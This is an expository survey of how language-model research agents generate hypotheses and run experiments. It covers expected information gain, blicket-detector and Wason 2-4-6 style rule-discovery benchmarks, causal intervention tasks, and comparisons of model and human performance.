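# Hypothesis generation and active experimentation by language model research agents

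## What forming, testing and revising a hypothesis involves

A hypothesis is a candidate explanation that predicts what some possible experiment would show. Experimenters propose hypotheses, choose tests that could count against them, and use the results to revise them. Researchers now have language models do the same work. Some models play games in which they must guess a hidden rule, some explore simulated laboratories, and some propose experiments for real laboratories.

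A language model has learned from many descriptions of experiments, so it can write something very like a laboratory notebook whether or not its experiments affect its conclusions. Such a record is therefore not enough to show that a research agent is trying to find something out when it runs an experiment. Judging that requires knowing what an experimenter does at each step and how an observer can distinguish good performance of that step from bad.

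### How an agent runs an experiment

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, taking an action, seeing the result and acting again. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either a final message, which ends the loop, or a tool call, such as a command to run. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

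The software surrounding the model is the scaffold, or harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, the tools, the guardrails and context management (control over what text the model sees) as parts of the harness. An agent runs experiments through its tools. One tool might place an object on a machine and another might set a temperature. The trace is the written record of the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and their results. Researchers who want to judge the inquiry as well as the answer work mostly from the trace.

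Some details of the loop affect how far a trace can be trusted. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, which can happen before the question is resolved. When a Codex history grows past a threshold, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version, so if an agent then ignores a result from early in a long run, the cause may be the scaffold rather than the model. The Codex history also contains a readable summary of the model's reasoning alongside an encrypted block, so even a complete trace does not show all of the reasoning.

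Within this loop, an experimenter forms a hypothesis, runs an experiment, revises the hypothesis in light of the result, and then decides whether to test again or stop. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes this cycle as alternating between conducting a good experiment and updating beliefs based on the result. Both steps have a standard mathematical form.

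### Bayes' rule and the worth of an experiment

Bayes' rule gives the update. Suppose an experimenter has a list of hypotheses and assigns each hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h)$, the prior. An experiment $x$ then produces an outcome $y$. The new probability of $h$, the posterior, is

$$p(h \mid x, y) = \frac{p(h)\,p(y \mid x, h)}{\sum_{h'} p(h')\,p(y \mid x, h')}$$

The likelihood, $p(y \mid x, h)$, is the probability of that outcome if $h$ is true. The update shifts probability from hypotheses under which the outcome was unlikely to those under which it was likely, and the denominator keeps the probabilities summing to one. If the outcome was equally likely under every hypothesis, the probabilities stay the same.

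Choosing the experiment takes a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is Shannon entropy, $H[p] = -\sum p \log_2 p$, in bits. Four equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 2 bits, and a certainty has 0. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits Lindley, in 1956, with the proposal to rate an experiment by the information it should yield on average. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define this expected information gain as the entropy before the experiment minus the entropy after it, averaged over the possible outcomes:

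$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid x)}\big[\,H[p(h)] - H[p(h \mid x, y)]\,\big]$$

An equivalent form, which *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) sets beside it, is easier to work by hand:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[p(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(h)}\big[H[p(y \mid x, h)]\big]$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is now, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew the true hypothesis. A coin toss is equally unpredictable in both cases, so its gain is zero. In a discriminating experiment, the outcome depends on which of the competing hypotheses is true, so the first term is high and the second is low.

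### A machine with four possible rules

Developmental psychologists study causal learning with a "blicket detector", a machine that responds when someone places the right objects on it. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) traces the device to work by Gopnik and Sobel in 2000, and *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) gives human adults and language models a text version. A simplified case with two objects, A and B, shows how the formulas work. The machine follows one of four rules, all equally likely at the start: A lights it up and B is irrelevant, B lights it up and A is irrelevant, either one is enough, or it needs both.

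| On the machine | A triggers it | B triggers it | Either is enough | Both needed | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | light | light | light | light | 0 bits |
| A alone | light | dark | light | dark | 1 bit |
| B alone | dark | light | light | dark | 1 bit |
| nothing | dark | dark | dark | dark | 0 bits |

Placing A and B together cannot help identify the rule, because all four rules predict that the machine will light. Placing A alone provides one bit of information, because two rules predict light and two do not. If the machine lights, "A triggers it" and "either is enough" each have a probability of one half, and the other two rules are eliminated. Repeating the test with A would then provide no information, while placing B alone would provide another bit. Testing A alone and then B alone always identifies the rule, because the pair of tests has four possible results,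 one for each rule. Together, the tests remove the 2 bits of uncertainty present at the start.

The same test can be more informative for one experimenter than for another, depending on what they already believe. Suppose an experimenter is 90 per cent sure that either object is enough and divides the rest equally among the other rules. Placing A alone now has an expected gain of only 0.35 bits, because the experimenter already expects the machine to light up. If it stays dark, the favoured rule is eliminated and two rules remain at even odds, which raises the entropy from 0.63 bits to 1. Expected gain is never negative, but a single result can properly leave someone less certain than before. An experimenter who is completely sure of one rule expects to gain 0 bits from any experiment. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules* makes the related point that agents that track a single best guess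 get little guidance from it on what to test next.

Rainforth and colleagues warn that the measure is only as good as the model behind it. For example, the machine might follow a fifth rule, lighting for exactly one object but not for two. An experimenter who hasn't thought of this rule tests A, sees light, tests B, sees light, and concludes that either is enough. Testing A and B together would expose the mistake, but without the fifth rule on the list, the calculated value of that test was zero. When the fifth rule is included and all five rules are equally likely, its value is 0.72 bits. Coming up with hypotheses and choosing between them are therefore hard to grade separately, because a poor list of hypotheses can make a good test look useless.

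The choice of test can determine whether experiments separate competing hypotheses. In the simulations of *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), which did not involve language models, random choices left no evidence after 32 trials that the leading hypothesis was more likely than its rivals. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules*, whose system used GPT-4 Turbo to propose hypotheses, found that language models were effective at proposing and revising rules but did not consistently beat random guessing when they proposed experiments. Those models are now several generations old, but the finding is still a reason to grade proposing hypotheses, choosing experiments and revising hypotheses separately.

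The calculation gets hard outside toy cases. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) applies the measure to a shopping assistant, where each experiment is a question to the customer and each hypothesis is a product. It approximates the measure because the exact computation is intractable. A researcher who built the simulated world has the true probabilities to work with, but nobody has them for a real laboratory.

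### Observation, intervention and structural causal models

An experimenter chooses what to change, but much evidence comes from observation alone, which cannot settle some causal questions however much data is collected. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) gives the example of symptoms and diseases, whose joint distribution does not show whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Answering that requires either causal assumptions or an intervention, which means setting or shifting a variable and observing what follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably external causal process with no essential connection to human action, so an agent's tool call can qualify.

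A structural causal model makes the difference exact. It consists of a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and an equation for each variable that computes its value from its causes and from background factors outside the model. Take a crystal whose radiation $z$ affects its temperature $x$, which in turn affects its resonance frequency $y$:

$$z = u_z, \qquad x = 2z + u_x, \qquad y = 3x + u_y$$

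The $u$ terms are the background factors. An intervention that holds the temperature at 5 replaces the middle equation with $x = 5$ and leaves the other two alone. The frequency becomes $15 + u_y$, and the radiation does not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes such an intervention as "breaking the arrows" that point into the variable. The method depends on the other equations staying the same when one is replaced. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of three current frameworks, says that structural models emphasise this invariance.

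In a rival model, temperature drives both radiation and frequency, and radiation affects neither. If the background factors follow bell curves, the rival's coefficients can take values that make its records match those of the first model exactly. More records would then give no information about which model is right. Setting the radiation and measuring the temperature would distinguish them, because only the first model predicts a change. An experiment that sets the temperature and measures only the frequency would not help, since both models predict the same rise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* gives the general result that data of one kind, such as observations, virtually always leave questions of a higher kind, such as the effects of interventions, underdetermined.

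The crystals come from *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test environment in which an agent reads earlier measurements, intervenes on one synthetic crystal and then predicts the frequency of another that obeys the same hidden equations. Its controls shift a variable's baseline and leave the incoming arrows in place, whereas a textbook intervention removes them. An agent that confuses the two will draw wrong conclusions from accurate data. For example, with radiation at 1 and the background factors at zero, a textbook intervention that sets the temperature to 5 gives a frequency of 15. Setting the CausaLab control to 5 gives a temperature of 7, because the radiation still adds 2, and a frequency of 21.

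### Five marks of inquiry

What would an observer look for in a trace? Five things, all of which a researcher can check without any view on what goes on inside the model:

1. The agent chooses experiments that separate the hypotheses still in play. In a simulated world researchers can put a number on this. Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, built ten such worlds and scored each experiment by its expected information gain.
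2. The agent takes up the results, so that what it observed affects what it later claims or does. A simple check is whether its final hypothesis fits the data that it collected itself.
3. The agent revises its beliefs when the results call for it. This asks for more than uptake, since an agent can report a result accurately and keep the hypothesis that the result refutes. To see revision, researchers need the agent's hypothesis at each step, which CausaLab requires it to write down in a fixed format.
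4. The agent stops when the question is settled, and not before. The opposite failure is premature commitment, which means settling on an answer while affordable experiments could still refute it.
5. The findings carry over to new cases. CausaLab tests this with its second crystal. Gandhi and colleagues have the agent explain its findings to a novice model that saw none of the experiments, and then measure how well the novice predicts.

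All five depend on the question being asked. If the question is only whether A alone lights the machine, one test settles it, and an agent is right to stop there. If the question is whether A and B together light it, the four rules already agree, so no experiment is needed. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* notes that Lindley proposed his measure for cases where the only purpose is to gain knowledge. An agent whose task rewards only a correct prediction may have good reason to leave part of the mechanism unexplored, so a low score on the first mark can reflect the task as much as the agent's skill. Goal-directedness, the degree to which an agent uses its abilities to bring about a given end, is a separate question.

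A correct final answer doesn't establish any of the five, although checking only the answer would be much less work. On the four-rule machine, an agent that guesses without running any tests is right a quarter of the time, and one that quits after a single test is right half the time. An agent that starts with the true rule in mind is right without having revised anything.

The gap between accurate predictions and accurate causal models also appears outside toy cases. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2-high crystals with six variables and let it read records without intervening. It predicted the second crystal's frequency correctly 92 per cent of the time, but its stated causal graph scored only 0.47 on a scale where 1 means every true arrow and no false ones. When it could combine records with its own interventions, accuracy fell to 80 per cent and the graph score rose to 0.80. A ranking by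 final answers would therefore put the condition without experiments first. In another comparison, the smaller GPT-5-mini was given a ready-made series of good interventions instead of choosing its own. Its accuracy on four-variable crystals rose from 48 to 90 per cent, but its graphs got worse.

One correct prediction for a similar new crystal does not establish even the fifth mark, because an equation that fits the frequency can make that prediction with some of the graph's arrows wrong. The error would show only in cases where the true and false graphs give different predictions.

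The traces added most to the scores by showing how agents stop experimenting. In CausaLab's four- and five-variable tasks, successful and failed runs both left about half of the allowed interventions unused. They differed in how well the final hypothesis fit the agent's own data, and failed runs mostly ended with hypotheses that mispredicted measurements the agent already had. Yang and colleagues then had the agent check its hypothesis against those data before committing to it, and four-variable accuracy rose from 48 to 60 per cent. The size of the effect is uncertain because, with about fifty graphs and one run on each, the increase amounts to about six more correct answers.

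Wrong answers are ambiguous in the same way. An agent allowed one test on the four-rule machine can place A alone, read the light correctly, discard the two rules the result refutes, and still pick the wrong one of the two that remain.

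## Guessing a hidden rule: tests adapted from psychology

Psychologists have long studied hypothesis testing with a guessing game about three numbers, and researchers now give versions of it to language models. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. Participants wrote down more sets of three numbers (triples), with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each triple fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. Participants who announced a wrong rule could continue, for up to 45 minutes in total.

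The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six participants got it right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. By the end, 21 had found the rule, according to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the task for language models.

One participant tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and then 1, 3, 5. All four fitted the rule, and she announced that it was to start with any number and add two each time. Her tests couldn't distinguish that rule from the real one, because every triple she tried fitted both. Another participant started with similar triples but then tried 6, 4, 2, which didn't fit, and 1, 17, 23, which did. The first rule she announced was correct.

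Wason measured this difference by counting how many of each participant's triples conflicted with the reasons given so far and dividing by how many agreed with them. The ratio averaged 1.79 among the six who were right first time and 0.24 among the 22 who were wrong. The six also tried more triples before announcing a rule, 8 on average compared with fewer than 4. After participants were told a rule was wrong, their next triple still fitted it in more than half of cases, and three participants announced the same rule again in different words.

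### When a positive test can refute a hypothesis

A positive test tries a case that fits the current hypothesis, and a negative test tries one that does not. Wason's participants mostly made positive tests, which he interpreted as a failure to look for disproof. However, Klayman and Ha (1987) showed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that a positive test can refute some wrong hypotheses but not others, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. In each row below, the player's hypothesis is "increasing by 2".

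| True rule | The hypothesis is | A positive test | A negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | 6, 8, 10: yes, not refuted | 2, 4, 7: yes, refuted |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | 1, 3, 5: no, refuted | 2, 4, 7: no, not refuted |
| Three even numbers | partly right | 1, 3, 5: no, refuted | 4, 6, 2: yes, refuted |

Consider a player whose hypothesis is "numbers increasing by 2". If the true rule is "increasing numbers", every triple that fits the hypothesis also fits the rule, so a player who makes only positive tests always gets a yes and never discovers the error. If the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", every triple that breaks the hypothesis also breaks the rule, so a player who makes only negative tests learns nothing. Wason designed his game so that the obvious hypotheses were too narrow, but a player cannot know this at the start, which is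 a reason to try both kinds of test.

Negative tests can also be uninformative in Wason's own game. The triple 6, 4, 2 gets a no, which is what "increasing by 2" predicts. A negative test picked at random would refute the hypothesis only about one time in six, because only about one random triple in six is in increasing order. Wason advised taking a triple like those that had already fitted the rule and changing it to violate the hypothesis, as in 2, 4, 7.

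Klayman and Ha argued that preferring positive tests is often a good rule of thumb. In one of their examples, an astrophysicist has a hypothesis about which kinds of star have planets. If planets are very rare around all other kinds, observing those other stars will almost never turn up a counterexample, but observing the favoured kind can quickly show that the hypothesis is wrong. The term "confirmation bias" is best kept for cases where someone sticks to positive tests even though only negative tests could expose the error.

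### Which tests language models choose

Jhaveri and colleagues built a larger version of the number game. They had a language model write four sets of four rules, such as "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3", and replaced one rule in each set with a rule that people had proposed in earlier studies, such as "all odd". Each set had five starting triples that fitted all four of its rules. Each rule was the hidden rule in one game per starting triple, which made 80 games in total. In each of a game's 45 rounds, the model being tested stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. It never learned whether a guess was right, and a game counted as a success if any guess matched the hidden rule.

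Because the model states a guess before every test, software can classify the test. A second model turned each guess into a short Python function, and running the function on the proposed triple showed whether the test was compatible with the guess (positive) or incompatible with it (negative). The measure of bias is the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests, added up over all games $e$ and counted until the first correct guess:

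$$\text{I:C} = \frac{\sum_e I_e}{\sum_e C_e}$$

A ratio of 1 means equal numbers of negative and positive tests, and a ratio of 0.14 means that about one test in eight was negative. These ratios are not comparable with Wason's, because he compared each triple with all the reasons a participant had given so far and averaged across participants.

In one example game, the hidden rule is "all even" and the first triple is 12, −36, −36. The model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, is told that both fit the rule, and keeps its guess. A single test of 2, 4, 6 would have refuted the guess.

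The study's "eleven models" are eight models from 2024 and 2025, three of which played both with and without thinking mode, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering. With plain instructions, success ranged from 6 per cent for the smallest model without thinking mode to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra instructions raised Gemini's rate to 78 per cent. All eleven made more positive tests than negative ones, with negative-to-positive ratios between 0.14 and 0.72. GPT-4o found the rule in 9 of its 80 games, and in all nine its first guess, made before any test, was right.

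Thinking mode raised success without reducing the bias. The same three Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, played in both modes:

| Model | Success, no thinking | Success, thinking | I:C, no thinking | I:C, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

For the largest of the three models, the share of negative tests fell from a third to about an eighth while the success rate rose. Better reasoning must therefore have helped in some other way, perhaps by suggesting better guesses or by learning more from each answer. The scaffold may also have contributed, because it deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the history before each new prompt, so the model could see which triples it had tried but not why it had tried them.

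A second study, *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), used words instead of numbers, partly because models have probably read about 2-4-6 in training. Its categories come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. The player sees three items from a narrow category and must find the broad category that serves as the rule. In one game the items are "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", all vertebrates, and the rule is "animal". On each turn the player either tests three new items, stating its current hypothesis, or guesses the rule and is told whether it is right. The player has 20 turns, and a second copy of the same model answers its questions.

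Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75 per cent of games, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68 per cent. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41 per cent. Small models did poorly even with extended reasoning, with GPT-5-Nano finding the rule in only 12 per cent of games.

The stronger reasoning models did not favour positive tests here. Positive tests made up 27 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and 39 per cent of GPT-5-Mini's, compared with 66 to 82 per cent for the models without extended reasoning. It's unclear whether this result differs from the number study's because of the models or the game, since both had changed. But it does mean that language models don't always prefer positive tests.

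### Whether negative tests lead to success

Models that ran more negative tests found more rules in both studies. Across the twelve models in the word game, the correlation between the share of positive tests and the success rate was −0.78. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games and estimated that a game with only positive tests had about one sixtieth the odds of success of a game with none. Wrong answers from the model that judged the tests had no clear effect.

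The causation behind a correlation like this can run in either direction. An agent may keep making positive tests because it is stuck on a wrong guess and has run out of other ideas. The I:C ratio is especially open to this problem because a failed game adds all 45 rounds to the count, while a successful game adds only the rounds before the correct guess.

Experiments that change how a model tests are better evidence. Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two sets of instructions from studies of people. Think-in-Opposites instructs the model to pick a feature of the example, imagine a triple that is opposite in that respect, and test whether it still fits the rule. Dual-Goal replaces "fits" and "does not fit" with two made-up labels, DAX and MED, and instructs the model to find the rule for each. Averaged over the six models in thinking mode and both sets of instructions, success rose from 42 to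 56 per cent, and the ratio of negative to positive tests also rose. Without thinking mode, Think-in-Opposites raised success by about 6 percentage points on average, and Dual-Goal lowered it by about 6.

Success rates on some kinds of rule changed a lot, which the averages don't show. Under Dual-Goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on rules about signs, such as "all negative", rose from 40 to 93 per cent, a gain of eight games out of 15, while its success on rules about odd and even numbers fell from 87 to 53 per cent, a loss of five games out of 15.

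Dual-Goal also makes the measure of bias harder to interpret. Klayman and Ha describe an earlier experiment in which people given the DAX and MED labels succeeded much more often, although they made even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated the labels as two separate hypotheses and made positive tests of each. A positive test of the MED rule is normally a triple that breaks the DAX rule, so Jhaveri and colleagues' software would count it as a negative test. The instructions may help by giving the player a second hypothesis to confirm, without making it more likely to try to refute the first.

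A further experiment suggests that thinking of the right rule is a large part of the difficulty. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, in thinking mode, a list of possible rules, told them that all were equally likely and allowed only four tests. Each starting triple was compatible with twelve rules, and four yes-or-no answers can in principle distinguish sixteen. With plain instructions, the models succeeded in 69 to 79 per cent of these games, compared with 21 to 41 per cent in the main games, where they had to think of the rule themselves and had 45 rounds. The comparison is loose because the two sets of games also differ in other ways. When the models were given the list, Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio of negative to positive tests for the two larger ones, but success stayed at 79 per cent for one and rose only from 77 to 79 for the other. In the main games,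 negative tests may have helped partly because an unexpected yes led the models to consider features they had overlooked.

The researchers then tried to train the behaviour into a model so that it would no longer need the instructions. They collected 72,000 test turns, including turns from failed games, from a model given the Think-in-Opposites instructions. They fine-tuned a model given only the plain instructions to produce the same turns. On new rules, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41 to 64 per cent. Qwen3-8B's rose from 21 to 59 per cent after training on the larger model's turns, but only to 35 per cent after training on its own, though that gain could be due to chance.

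Some of this improvement carried over to another task. On a text version of the blicket detector, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57 to 77 per cent with no further training, although the untrained model reached 86 per cent when given instructions written for that task. None of the fine-tuned 8B models improved significantly, so the evidence of transfer to a new kind of experiment comes from only one model. The smaller model did get better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. When the researchers told it that an answer was wrong and let it retry up to five times, it solved 60 per cent of the problems from the AIME 2025 competition, against 33 per cent before fine-tuning. However, this task doesn't involve choosing an experiment, and the model doesn't have to work out for itself that its answer is wrong.

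Neither the I:C ratio nor the share of positive tests shows whether a given test could have refuted the hypothesis. In the number game, even positive tests often can. For example, if the starting triple is −27, 8, 27 and the hidden rule is "exactly two odd", a model that guesses "at least one odd" has too broad a hypothesis, and the positive test 1, 2, 4 refutes it. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point but keep Wason's measure, arguing that their hidden rules are generally broad.

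To address this problem, Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini compare every stated hypothesis with the true rule and label it too narrow, too broad, partly overlapping, separate or correct. For nearly all models, more than half of the hypotheses were too narrow, and only a negative test can refute a hypothesis of that kind. The researchers then calculated the share of tests that had refuted the hypothesis. It ranged from 18 per cent for Llama-4-Maverick to 59 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, and its correlation with the share of positive tests was −0.94. The share of positive tests is therefore a guide to how useful a model's testing is in this game, although one of the models being compared supplied the labels.

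The design partly explains the strength of the result. All 100 games start from a narrow category and have only five answers among them: animal, artifact, body part, food and plant. A player that always tries something broader will do well here but badly in a game where its first idea is too broad. An agent that rejects a hypothesis also needs a better one to replace it. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its hypotheses more often than any other model, but GPT-5.2-Chat, which refuted its own in about half of its tests, found the most rules.

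### Settling early on the wrong kind of rule

In the failed word games, models replaced their hypotheses with ones that were no better. Hypotheses that only partly overlapped the target were more common than in successful games, by 27 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Chat. Models also shifted from rules about the words' meaning to rules about their spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat did this at least once in 23 of the 25 games it failed (92 per cent). This may be partly because failed games run to the turn limit, which gives a model more chances to try something odd.

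BBQ-Bench (Wu, Zhang and Zhang, January 2026) has a clearer example of an agent getting stuck. Each of its 20 tasks is a hidden function on numbers or strings of letters. The agent submits inputs, sees the outputs, writes notes of up to 300 words for the next round, and then predicts the outputs for a set of test inputs. It solves the task if every prediction is right. After reading the transcripts, Wu and colleagues concluded that a likely cause of failure was settling on a false hypothesis too early. In their reading, successful runs tried a wider range of inputs and kept more hypotheses open for longer. They don't report how often each pattern occurred.

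In one task, the function moves the alphabetically lowest letter of a string forward by one place, the second lowest by two, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept submitting strings whose letters were already in alphabetical order. In these strings, each letter's alphabetical rank matches its position, so the function appears to move the first letter by one place, the second by two, and so on. Both rules turn "abc" into "bdf". An unsorted string distinguishes them, because the true function turns "cab" into "fbd", while the mistaken rule would turn it into "dce".

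GPT-4.1 settled on the mistaken rule within five queries and kept it for the rest of the 20-query run. Until the nineteenth query it submitted only sorted strings, which could not expose the error. The nineteenth string was unsorted and its output contradicted the rule, but GPT-4.1 did not notice. The stronger GPT-5.1 got stuck in a similar way on a string task. It decided early that only patterns of repeated letters mattered, submitted strings full of a's and b's, and was still pursuing an idea unrelated to the function after 100 queries.

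Wu and colleagues checked whether the notes were to blame, since a false belief written down in one round carries over to the next. They ran GPT-4.1 on the same function 200 times with only the examples supplied at the start, and it identified the function 13 times. They then ran ten longer trials in which the model could make queries and see the results but did not get its old notes back. It succeeded once in 219 attempts, before it had made any queries. They concluded that the extra data itself did harm, because the model fitted patterns that held only in the inputs it happened to choose. This result comes from one older model on one function. If the effect generalizes, giving an agent more experiments will not help unless it also chooses them better.

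### Why the scores differ

Gemini 3 Pro did best on BBQ-Bench, succeeding in 74 of 80 attempts (92.5 per cent). It and GPT-5.1 beat the human comparison group of 12 first-year students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the Claude models in the study did not. The three studies set quite different tasks, so this result alone does not show that the problem is nearly solved.

| | Jhaveri and colleagues | Bertolazzi and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
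|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule | property of three numbers | word category | function on numbers or letters |
| Result of a test | yes or no | yes or no | the function's output |
| Limit | 45 rounds | 20 turns | 20 or 30 rounds |
| Response to a guess | none | right or wrong | run ends if all predictions are right |
| Best score | 78% | 75% | 92.5% |

The amount of information in each result probably matters most. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so even a perfect player needs several tests to separate a dozen rules. The output of a function can supply far more. Gemini 3 Pro identified $f(a,b,c) = 3a - 10b + 5c$ in three queries. Three can be enough for a function of this form, because the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) return the three coefficients directly. Gemini also found the threshold in "is $x$ greater than 58" by binary search, halving the range with each query,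 which is close to the best any experimenter could do with yes-or-no answers. The agents on BBQ-Bench could also run Python to look for patterns and check their ideas.

The BBQ-Bench score may also somewhat overstate experimental skill, because the test inputs an agent had to make predictions about could reveal the rule. In one run, GPT-5.1 favoured a hypothesis about repeated letters until it saw the test inputs, many of which contained "ab". It then switched to the correct rule, that the string contains "ab". Wu and colleagues found many other cases like this. The students stated their answers in words and had no test inputs to learn from, so the comparison with them favours the models.

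The scoring in the number game is generous in a different way, because any correct guess in 45 rounds counts, even if the model abandons it a round later. A model could therefore score by running through a long list of plausible rules without using its results. The games also have no human baseline. Wason's participants reached 72 per cent on a single rule, but under different conditions, so their score is a poor comparison for the 75 per cent in the word game.

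The studies also tested different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest in the number game, while BBQ-Bench and the word game included models from late 2025 and after. Wu and colleagues report that the best scores on their tasks rose quickly over the preceding six months. The success rates therefore describe the models tested, and newer models may well do better.

### What a single clean rule leaves out

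Klayman and Ha list three simplifications that rule-discovery games share. First, the feedback is always accurate. Second, only one rule counts as correct, and even a close rule counts as wrong. Third, the correct rule must cover every case that fits and no case that doesn't. Each simplification makes an experimenter's work easier to score but less like research.

The feedback in these games is accurate, so one contradictory result is enough to rule out a hypothesis. In a laboratory, an unexpected reading may come from a contaminated sample or a faulty instrument, so a careful scientist repeats the measurement before giving up a well-supported theory. An agent trained to drop its hypothesis at the first contradiction would do well in these games but might abandon good ideas too quickly elsewhere, and its game scores would not reveal this problem.

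How a test scores near misses matters for similar reasons. A player who says "numbers increasing by equal steps" in Wason's game has noticed something true about 2, 4, 6 but gets no credit. Scientists often work for years with a theory they know is approximate, and they need to know where it fails as well as whether it does. The experiments are also simple. Each one is a triple, a few words or a string, all take equally little effort to run, and the agent never has to decide what to measure or how. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may correlate only weakly with real research and that it lacks uncontrolled variables and messier hypotheses, among other things.

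The games also relieve the player of much of the decision to stop. The number game runs for 45 rounds whatever the model believes, and a BBQ-Bench run ends once every prediction is right. In the word game the player chooses when to guess, but a wrong guess uses up only one turn, and the player learns from it that it should keep looking. Wason made the same complaint about his own task, where participants could always announce a rule to find out whether it was correct, while "in real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences".

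## Discovering hidden causes by intervention

In a rule-discovery game, the player proposes a case and learns whether it fits the rule. In a causal task, the experimenter changes something, watches what else changes, and works out what causes what. Usually the experimenter must also decide when to stop, without anyone to confirm their guesses.

### Any one, or all of them

The simplest such task is the blicket detector, a machine that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The standard version has only two possible rules. Under the disjunctive rule any one blicket lights the machine, while under the conjunctive rule all the blickets must be on it. If A and B are blickets and C is not, A alone is enough under the disjunctive rule, but the conjunctive rule requires both A and B, with or without C.

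Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, gave 85 four- and five-year-olds a virtual detector with three objects. The children lit the detector within about 25 seconds on average and kept testing for roughly three minutes in all, although a researcher asked whether they wanted to try anything else. They were more likely to call a real blicket a blicket than to call another object one, but they made many mistakes. They also repeated combinations, often placing the objects in a different order. A repeat provides no information if only the two standard rules are possible, but Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the children may have been considering hypotheses the researchers had left out, such as a rule about order.

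Adults have often done worse than children at inferring that an effect requires several objects together. In earlier experiments, where the researcher chose the evidence, preschoolers readily inferred such a rule when the evidence supported it, while adults tended to assume that any one object was enough.

The all-needed rule is not harder in itself. Four objects allow 16 possible sets of blickets, and two rules make that 32 hypotheses. Suppose the blickets are A and B, and compare two ways of testing:

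| Four tests | Any-one rule | All-needed rule |
|---|---|---|
| One object at a time: A, B, C, D | light, light, dark, dark: solved | all dark: 12 hypotheses left |
| One object missing: BCD, ACD, ABD, ABC | all light: 12 hypotheses left | dark, dark, light, light: solved |

Testing single objects makes the any-one rule easy to discover and the all-needed rule hard, while starting with everything on the machine and removing one object at a time has the opposite effect. The best first test is a pair of objects. Half of the 32 hypotheses predict that the machine will light, so the result gives one full bit of information.

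### Adults and language models at the same machine

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* tested whether adults still struggle when they choose the tests themselves. The researchers renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that nobody would recognise the word, and recruited 306 adults. A third of them explored a machine with four objects, choosing what to test and when to stop. They then said which objects were nexioms and picked one of the two rules. Six language models explored the same machine, in 24 trials for each rule. A trial counted as solved only if both the rule and the exact set of nexioms were right.

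| | Any-one rule solved | All-needed rule solved | Tests per solved all-needed trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12.0 |

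Two thirds of the adults solved the all-needed rule, so their earlier trouble with it came partly from not being able to choose the evidence. GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules, and the other models did much worse on the all-needed rule. The 24 trials provide less evidence than 24 independent trials would, because they consist of six pairs of objects, each repeated four times, at a setting that makes a model's outputs vary little.

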